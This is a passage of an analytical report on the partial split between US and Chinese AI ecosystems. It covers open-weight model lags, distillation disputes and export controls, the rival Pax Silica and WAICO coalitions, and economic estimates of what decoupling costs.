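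Chinese models have gained less ground with large American companies. Three providers account for about 88 percent of US enterprises' use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models. Elsewhere, people often choose models for practical reasons that have little to do with loyalty to a bloc. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' decisions in terms of affordability, access and agency.

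Much of this use also depends on American hardware. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) found in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 providers with headquarters outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. They call this a paradox because the data centers that strengthen America's position in chips and cloud services also help Chinese models compete. Chinese developers also earn money from this hosting. Moonshot requires companies that serve Kimi K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it. A company in Brazil might therefore use a Chinese model on American chips in an American-owned data center and pay companies in both countries, an arrangement unlike anything in Separate Silos.

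### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on one index of capability. For each open-weight model, it measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta, United States | 71 days |
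| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek, China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot, China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Moonshot, China | 64 days |
| Ergo (2026) | Amazon, United States | 175 days |

The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. They scored 337 and 323, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap between the labs is probably larger.

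Other measurements also put the gap at months. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune their models to public tests, and the questions from those tests can end up in the training data.

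American and European alternatives exist but are weaker. Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1, 2026, and the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says Mistral does not compete at the frontier and warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese models uncritically replace one dependency with another. Even so, a European company can run either kind on its own machines, where no foreign government can turn it off.

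### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Martens (2025) explains that answers that include the reasoning steps are especially useful because the model being trained then learns how to reach a solution. Developers often distill their own models, but the dispute is about Chinese companies that allegedly distill American models without permission.

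CISAC's *China's AI Heist* argues for countering distillation. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that in the fall of 2026, three US security agencies acted against distillation and OpenAI published its first report on its efforts to stop it. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's gains came mainly from its own architecture. 佘 adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved further even after American companies strengthened their defenses.

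Moonshot's reply is convincing about architecture, because a model's answers do not reveal how to design a better one. The argument from K3.1 Pro is weaker. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a post-trained version of K3, so a new architecture can't explain its improvement over K3, and post-training is the stage at which another model's answers help most. Moonshot could also have collected such answers before the defenses improved, though none of this proves that it did. The best test will be whether the gap widens over several releases while the defenses hold.

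### Limits on access to closed models

Closed models are much easier to divide. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. China also blocks many foreign websites, and its 2023 rules require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

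Washington briefly went much further in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check users' nationality. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). DW reported that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later and had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

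The order made no exception for allies, so users in London and Tokyo were cut off for those weeks just like users in Beijing. In the Separate Silos scenario, too, countries raise barriers one by one before any blocs form.

### García-Herrero's asymmetric split

In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, the economist Alicia García-Herrero (2026) argues that governments can separate hardware supply chains, but that software spreads too easily for a clean break. Whether a layer splits depends on whether a single actor can control it. A few companies make advanced chips, and officials can count and stop shipments. Model weights are already on computers around the world, and distillation is hard to detect. The likely result is divided hardware and models that still spread between blocs.

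The evidence supports much of this, with two qualifications. First, restricted hardware also reached Chinese companies, which obtained many chips through other countries and rented others abroad. Second, governments can control some models but not others. The June order shows that a government can cut off a closed model within hours.

Control over hardware also gives governments some control over open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which take up 3,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would require 22 of these chips. Most users of such a model therefore depend on a cloud provider, and Washington could order American providers to stop offering Chinese models. That would remove the easiest access, though companies could use their own servers and people could run smaller models on laptops. So far, American cloud companies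 continue to offer these models. García-Herrero's argument is strongest for models that are small or already widely copied, and it depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights.

### Research and researchers

Research links between the United States and China have weakened but continue. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI publications with authors in both countries roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 percent from 2020 to 2021, the slowest annual growth in that period. When the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

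The think tank MacroPolo tracked where top AI researchers work, using papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of the top fifth of researchers working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent. The share working outside their home country fell from 55 to 42 percent. This is the direction Separate Silos describes, but it happened mainly because Chinese universities trained many more of these researchers and Chinese companies had more jobs for them, rather than because of closed borders.

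Of 100 top Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one when the Carnegie Endowment followed up in 2025. Code and methods still circulate between the two countries. *TrainBridge*, for instance, tests Huawei's chips on an American open-source training contest and on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. However, the Stanford and MacroPolo figures end in 2021 and 2022, so they would not reflect any sharp break since then.

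### Closed networks

Networks close in two steps in the scenario: states with strict controls tighten them, and then former supporters of an open internet follow.

The first step is well under way. Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in March 2022 and began slowing down YouTube in 2024. In 2025 it repeatedly cut off mobile internet in many regions, sometimes leaving only approved sites available. That year it also required sellers to install Max, a state-backed messaging app, on new phones. Worldwide, the advocacy group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, more than in any earlier year. Freedom House, which rates 72 countries, found in 2025 that internet freedom had declined for the fifteenth year in a row, with conditions worsening in 28 countries and improving in 17.

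There is little sign of the second step. Democracies have restricted particular services instead of closing their networks. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, and the United States passed a law in 2024 to force TikTok's sale. After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in early 2025, Australia, Taiwan and several American states banned it from government devices. These bans protect official data and usually leave private citizens free to use the service. An Australian company can also still run DeepSeek's model weights on its own servers without sending data to China.

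### Has innovation atrophied?

In 2021, when the National Intelligence Council published its scenario, OpenAI's Codex solved about 29 percent of a set of short programming exercises on its first attempt. By late 2026, AI agents were working through long programming tasks, and Chinese and American models had similar scores on some of the hardest tests. 佘 reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures such work, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 and the American model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4.

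Some of this progress was a response to the barriers. Meituan's chips had less memory than Nvidia's, so it designed LongCat to need less computation and spread the training across chips in six ways. But separation also wastes effort, because the engineers who rebuild working CUDA code for Ascend could have spent that time on something new. Chinese developers have advanced rapidly under export controls, but they would probably have advanced faster with more Nvidia chips.

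It also does not refute the council's prediction, which describes a much fuller separation than today's. In 2026 countries still attract foreign researchers and work together across borders, and developers everywhere can study and build on the strongest Chinese models. AI research is also unusually able to withstand a split, because the United States and China are each large enough to fund their own. Smaller countries, and fields that attract less money, would probably suffer from losing foreign partners much sooner.

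## Whether countries are forming blocs, and what separation costs

Two coalitions now compete for the countries that can't build AI technology alone. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) seven months later. In AI, countries are gathering around the United States and China rather than the five centers in Separate Silos, and more than half of the world's states belong to neither coalition. World trade reached a record in 2025 even though trade between the United States and China fell by more than a quarter. Economic models predict heavy losses from a full split, but most of those losses have not happened.

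### Pax Silica and WAICO

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, the initiative had 25 signatories. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of these, including the EU, Germany and Kazakhstan, joined around a summit in June. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

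China's premier proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

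| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Members | 25 by August 2026, including the EU, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates | 38 by November 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan |
| What members commit to | Cooperation on supply chains, investment security and protecting sensitive technology | Cooperation on AI governance, technical standards and open-source AI |
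| What they can hope to receive | American technology, joint projects and some grants | Help with building AI capacity and a voice in setting standards |
| Legal form | Nonbinding declaration | Treaty that members still have to ratify |

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology and "intend" to strengthen their cooperation. It contains no quotas, deadlines or penalties. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as more a message to other countries than a policy, because it adds no new measures on chips.

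The benefits have also been modest. The State Department has offered three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a system in Panama's ports to speed up and track shipments of chips and minerals. Bean supports the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but found few tangible results by August, and notes that critics also object to the absence of Canada and Mexico.

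WAICO has a more formal structure but probably requires little more of its members. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Common standards could eventually tie members' systems to Chinese technology. But the organization is not yet fully operational, and according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), China became the first country to ratify the agreement only in November.

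Joining Pax Silica does not guarantee easy access to American chips. Singapore is a founding member, but the US rule of November 2026 requires a license to ship chips there because Washington worried that they would go on to China. The rule applies to four other countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, both founders of WAICO.

A smaller group may be moving toward closer cooperation. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reports that ten countries signed a further declaration in November against the unauthorized transfer and misuse of technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, but not the EU. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that the declaration provides for five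 working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. If those groups agree on common export controls, Pax Silica will have its first real barrier around a set of members.

### The letter about choosing sides

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed an "AI Opportunity Statement". It commits them to policies that favor growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In August, Reuters obtained an undated draft of a State Department letter to the signatories. The department did not name China, but wrote that a place in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations.

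Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The department refused to comment on the draft, and no one has publicly confirmed since then that it sent the letter. But it publicly stated a similar policy in October. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the department as ruling out trusted partnership for countries "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advance a competing vision. The word "substantively" could allow a country to be a trusted partner if it keeps its seat in WAICO but does little there.

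Washington wants to deny China resources that it could use to build the most advanced AI, but it also presents Pax Silica as protection. When India joined in February, Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of the initiative, said the signatories were rejecting "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). China's restrictions on rare earths are the obvious example of such dependency. An American official gave another reason in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026), saying that a country loses credibility as a trusted partner if it also joins a Chinese initiative designed to promote a competing vision.

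Beijing says that AI should not belong to the major powers and that Washington is politicizing technology. At WAICO's launch, President Xi Jinping called for a "symphony of global collaboration" instead of one country's "solo performance", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees a more strategic motive, since the United States already has a network of allies while China has to win over uncommitted countries. Beijing's openness may also have limits, since Reuters reported that the Chinese government was considering restricting foreign access to some leading Chinese models.

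### Why Kazakhstan joined both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. As of late October it was the only country in both.

Kazakhstan wants American hardware above all. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, and that the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for a US export license. An American developer plans a $10 billion data center complex with 100,000 AI chips in Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. The two main Kazakh-language models use weights from the American company Meta.

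China supplies parts of several other layers and is a major investor in Kazakhstan, where local officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. WAICO also offers Kazakhstan a say in international standards, which matters because the government doesn't want the country to remain only a consumer of AI. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government hopes AI can become another export industry.

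Kazakhstan has something to offer both sides, including critical minerals and cheap electricity. But Washington can delay the chips for Ekibastuz by withholding licenses, while WAICO has no comparable benefit to take away. If the State Department forced a choice, Kazakhstan could lose its largest AI project by staying in WAICO or offend a powerful neighbor by leaving. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that the country was in a "very precarious spot" and did not want a binary choice.

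Most governments have avoided the problem by joining neither group. WAICO's 38 members, the countries that signed Pax Silica individually and the remaining EU states total roughly 80, so more than 100 of the UN's 193 members are outside both.

### Two centers, not five

Of the five centers in Separate Silos, the EU, Russia and India have each joined an AI group led by someone else.

The EU comes closest to the scenario because it wants its own technology base. When it joined Pax Silica, the European Commission linked the decision to "tech sovereignty" and its new Chips Act 2.0 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). In November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centers, for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026).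 The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*, 2026).

This would be a large change. A UN scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for everyone else. The new European centers will also probably need American-designed chips. Europe does have one strong source of leverage, ASML's lithography machines, but García-Herrero argues that it is giving this up.

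India has moved closer to the United States and is not building a separate AI bloc. The AI Diffusion Rule put India in the middle tier, with restricted access to advanced chips. Pax Silica promises access and has not attached licensing requirements (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). India also signed the November declaration, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. Its alignment is still partial, since it remains in BRICS with China and Russia, and Americans worry about its dependence on Chinese technology.

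Russia joined WAICO as a founder, along with Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. These are the countries one would expect in a Russian bloc, and they have joined an organization headquartered in Shanghai.

The order of events also differs from the scenario, in which blocs form after trade has broken down, to salvage what they can. The United States restricted China's access to chips in 2022 and founded Pax Silica three years later, while world trade was still growing. The coalition is meant to strengthen existing barriers against one rival, China.

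The United States and China are also still negotiating. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

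These talks are evidence against a complete political break, but weaker evidence against economic separation. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control and kept a hotline while trading very little. The US government also issued its rule on overseas data centers in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting.

### What has happened to trade

Governments have added trade barriers. In 2024, G20 countries introduced 2,402 new policies that distort trade and only 634 that liberalize it, according to the World Economic Forum's *We asked 5 economists about long-term economic trends*. Even so, Ralph Ossa, chief economist of the World Trade Organization (WTO), saw some fragmentation but no deglobalization in spring 2025.

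Later trade data supported that view. In December 2025, the UN's trade agency, UNCTAD, estimated that world trade in goods and services would exceed $35 trillion for the year, a record and about 7 percent more than in 2024. AI was one of the main reasons. The WTO found that chips, servers and other AI-related goods accounted for nearly half of the growth in goods trade in the first half of 2025. Competition over AI has led governments to restrict some shipments, but the data center boom has increased trade overall.

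Trade between the United States and China did fall sharply. US Census Bureau figures show the change in billions of dollars:

| US goods trade with China | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | 439 | 308 | −30% |
| Exports | 143 | 106 | −26% |
| Total | 582 | 415 | −29% |

China made up for the loss elsewhere. Its total exports grew by about 5 percent in 2025, with large increases to Africa and Southeast Asia, and its trade surplus reached a record of nearly $1.2 trillion.

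To see whether the world is dividing more broadly, economists group countries by foreign policy, often using UN votes. They compare trade between the groups with trade within them, after allowing for size, distance and other influences. Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2024) found in *Changing Global Linkages* that, since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, trade between a US-leaning and a China-leaning group had fallen about 12 percent relative to trade within the groups. Foreign direct investment between the groups had fallen about 20 percent on the same measure. The study predates the tariffs of 2025, so the gap has probably widened.

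Some of the missing trade now passes through other countries, which Gopinath and colleagues call "connectors". Vietnam and Mexico are the leading examples. When a Vietnamese factory assembles Chinese parts into a product for the American market, the United States records an import from Vietnam, though much of the value still comes from China. Relabeling finished Chinese goods is a different practice and appears to be less common. *Exports in Disguise?* (Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, 2024) compared national totals for each product and estimated that about 16 percent of Vietnam's exports to the United States in 2021 could be rerouted goods. The estimate fell to about 2 percent when the paper counted only products that the same company both imported from China and exported to the United States.

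Supply chains are therefore changing, as the scenario predicted, but many have become longer instead of staying within a bloc. The longer chains make trade more expensive, and the United States still partly depends on China.

### How economists estimate the cost of a split

Economists estimate the cost of separation with a model of what each region of the world produces and buys from the others. They divide the regions into blocs, make trade between the blocs more expensive, and calculate how companies and consumers would adjust. They then compare the resulting incomes with a baseline without those barriers.

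Góes and Bekkers (2022), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, divided the world into a western and an eastern bloc. In their harshest case, they added 160 percentage points to the cost of trade between the two. Suppose a machine costs $100 to make and existing trade costs add 50 percent. The price to a foreign buyer rises from

$100 × (1 + 0.5) = $150

to

$100 × (1 + 0.5 + 1.6) = $310

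At that price almost all trade between the blocs stops.

Their main addition was the spread of ideas. In their model, producers learn from the suppliers of the goods they buy, and learn most from suppliers with advanced technology. A country that stops importing advanced machines therefore also loses the chance to learn from them. Its productivity grows more slowly, so the loss builds up over time. Without this effect, the estimated losses are much smaller.

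Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021) modelled a narrower split for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*. They simulated higher barriers to high-tech trade between the main technology hubs, and in some cases other countries also had to align with one hub. The costs they counted were lost trade, slower learning and workers ending up in less productive industries.

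| Study | Type of split | Estimated loss compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cerdeiro and colleagues (IMF, 2021) | High-tech trade between hubs | Around 5 percent of GDP for many economies |
| Góes and Bekkers (2022) | Nearly all trade between two blocs | About 4 percent of income in a typical western region and 10 percent in a typical eastern one |
| IMF staff (2023) | Mild to severe trade barriers | 0.2 to 7 percent of world GDP, and 8 to 12 percent in some countries if technology also splits |
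| WTO (2025) | Two separate trading blocs | Nearly 7 percent of world GDP in the long run |

A loss of 7 percent means that the economy would be 7 percent smaller than it otherwise would have been, not 7 percent smaller than it is today. If world income would have grown from 100 to 150, it would grow to about 140 instead. At the size of the world economy in 2025, 7 percent is about $8 trillion a year, nearly twice the GDP of Japan.

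The estimates depend heavily on which countries are in each bloc and whether any can trade with both. Góes and Bekkers assigned countries to blocs by similarity in foreign policy, which put India in the eastern bloc with China. India's membership in Pax Silica makes that placement doubtful for technology. The models also give little information about the first few years of a split, when factories might have to close for lack of parts, and they do not count any gain in security.

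### Who loses most

Góes and Bekkers find that poorer regions lose the most, because they are furthest from the technological frontier and have the most to learn from abroad. The same regions suffer in Separate Silos, though the scenario emphasizes lost imports and export markets more than lost ideas.

The partial split so far has affected countries more unevenly. Vietnam has gained factories and exports because it can trade with both sides. Poor countries with small markets and few industries have less to offer and are more exposed when a large buyer raises tariffs. In April 2025 the United States threatened Lesotho, a small African exporter of clothing, with a 50 percent tariff. It later reduced the rate to 15 percent, but factories had already lost orders because of the uncertainty. The tariff was part of a general dispute about trade deficits, not a contest between blocs, but it shows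 how little protection small, poor countries have.

Consumers in rich countries have not yet seen the dramatic price increases in the scenario. US consumer prices rose 2.7 percent in the year to December 2025, although American tariffs were at their highest level in about 90 years. Companies absorbed some of the cost, and importers found other suppliers. Both would be harder in a full split, with fewer suppliers available.

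AI could make the economic models' estimates of the loss too high or too low. Góes and Bekkers assume that ideas travel with traded goods, but a programmer in Tanzania can download a Chinese AI model without importing any goods. Open-weight models could therefore spare poor countries part of the loss. But running the largest models still takes expensive chips or a foreign cloud provider, and a country that lost access to both would fall behind in a technology that is becoming more important to the whole economy.
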